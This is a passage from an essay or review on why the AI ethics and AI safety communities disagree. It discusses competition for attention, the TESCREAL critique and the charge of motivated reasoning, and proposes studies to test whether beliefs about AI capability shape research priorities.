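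Competition for attention is a more plausible motive. Häggström finds that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Anyone who thinks AI safety takes money and attention from people suffering now has a reason to want its claims to be false. But the competition may be partly imaginary. Häggström cites an analysis by Grunewald that found AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023 after the open letters about existential risk, though other events could explain the increase. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics. These preliminary results weaken the case that the two fields compete, but believing that they do can still bias people.

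### The charge that belief in AGI serves an ideology and an industry

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the opposite accusation in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for seven related movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the quest for AGI grew out of these movements and their hopes for a technological utopia. On this view, the belief that AGI is close and will decide humanity's future serves both an ideology and an industry that wants money and authority to build AGI.

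According to Häggström, who strongly opposes the paper, Torres thinks this history shows that even the AI safety researchers who now want to slow AI down can't be trusted, because they come from the same movements as the accelerationists. Torres expects them to join the race to superintelligence once they think they have solved the alignment problem. Torres regards superintelligence itself as a Western and colonial project.

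The evidence is mainly historical, and Häggström accepts some of it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 warning that AI could cause extinction, and kept racing to build more powerful systems. Until about 2022, few safety researchers would openly suggest slowing AI down, because they feared looking like Luddites. The recruitment for the adversarial collaboration also shows how closely the community's social ties and funding overlap. This is good evidence that people in AI safety have influenced one another, but much weaker evidence that they believe in AGI because the belief is useful to them.

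The origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. The astronomer Johannes Kepler studied the planets partly to find a divine harmony in their orbits, and he still described the orbits correctly. An ideological origin is a good reason to check a forecast. Many forecasts of AI progress have come true, so there is less reason to attribute them to a hidden motive. Forecasts of catastrophe have not been tested this way, so the forecasters' motives matter more in judging them.

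The argument about industry fits company leaders better than safety researchers who ask governments to stop the companies. It also doesn't easily explain why several safety researchers lengthened their timelines after GPT-5.

Bender's consistency is not good evidence for the same kind of accusation against her. Her view of meaning hardly changed after her prediction about arithmetic failed, but that view never depended on whether models could add. An accusation of motivated reasoning is too easy to make if it fits both people who change their minds and people who don't. The accuser needs to predict something that would not happen if the person were reasoning honestly.

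Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton unfairly. Hinton had said that superintelligent machines were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these problems "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström says the paper left that part out. The full statement shows that someone can rank catastrophe first without dismissing present injustice.

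### The same estimate of AI with different priorities

A high estimate of AI's abilities does not seem to be enough to make someone prioritize AI takeover. Chan and colleagues expected AI systems to become more agentic but wrote mostly about concentrated power, manipulation and accountability. Margaret Mitchell also takes AI's new abilities seriously without making takeover her main concern, as do Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan.

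*Why They Disagree* gives a particularly clear example from outside AI ethics. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thought the transition would make society richer and was not a cause for concern. Dalio thought it could create dangerous inequality and that governments needed a plan. They disagreed about whether the gains would spread and whether the labour market would correct itself, but also about what society owes those who lose out when most people benefit. Better measurements of AI's abilities would not settle any of these questions.

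The reverse combination exists too, in Gary Marcus and in the sceptics who considered a 1 percent risk alarming.

These cases show that a belief about capability doesn't fix a person's priorities, but such beliefs may still influence them. Nobody has counted how many such cases there are in either community. The people involved may also have lower estimates of AI capability than they seem to. Mitchell, for example, can consider an agent dangerous because it might empty a bank account, without believing that any agent could soon overpower humanity. The most convincing counterexample would be an ethics researcher who expects vastly superhuman AI within ten years, thinks it would be hard to control, and still puts discrimination first.

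### The missing ethics researchers

Neither the Forecasting Research Institute nor Field sampled AI ethics scholars as a group. The institute's sceptics were mostly superforecasters, who may have no special interest in discrimination or labour. Field sorted respondents into academics, industry professionals and safety researchers, so the results don't identify any ethics scholars among them. The podcast study compared optimists with pessimists, but an ethics researcher might think extinction unlikely and still be pessimistic about nearly every other effect of AI.

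These studies are therefore good evidence about why some people doubt AI will cause a catastrophe, but only indirect evidence about the split between the two communities.

Even with a perfect sample, correlations alone would not show whether beliefs about capability shape priorities or priorities shape beliefs. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people in both communities every year what AI can do and which risks deserve money, then seeing which answers change first. They could also show a randomly chosen half of the participants convincing proof of an ability that many of them doubted, then ask everyone to divide a research budget between discrimination and loss of control. If beliefs drive priorities, the people who saw the proof should usually spend more on loss of control than those who didn't.

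A different experiment could test for motivated reasoning. It would use two versions of a study with identical methods, one concluding that an AI agent is highly capable and the other that it isn't. Ethics and safety researchers would each read one version and rate its methods. If ethics researchers found more flaws in the version with the highly capable agent, and safety researchers found more in the other version, their priorities would probably be affecting how they judge the evidence.
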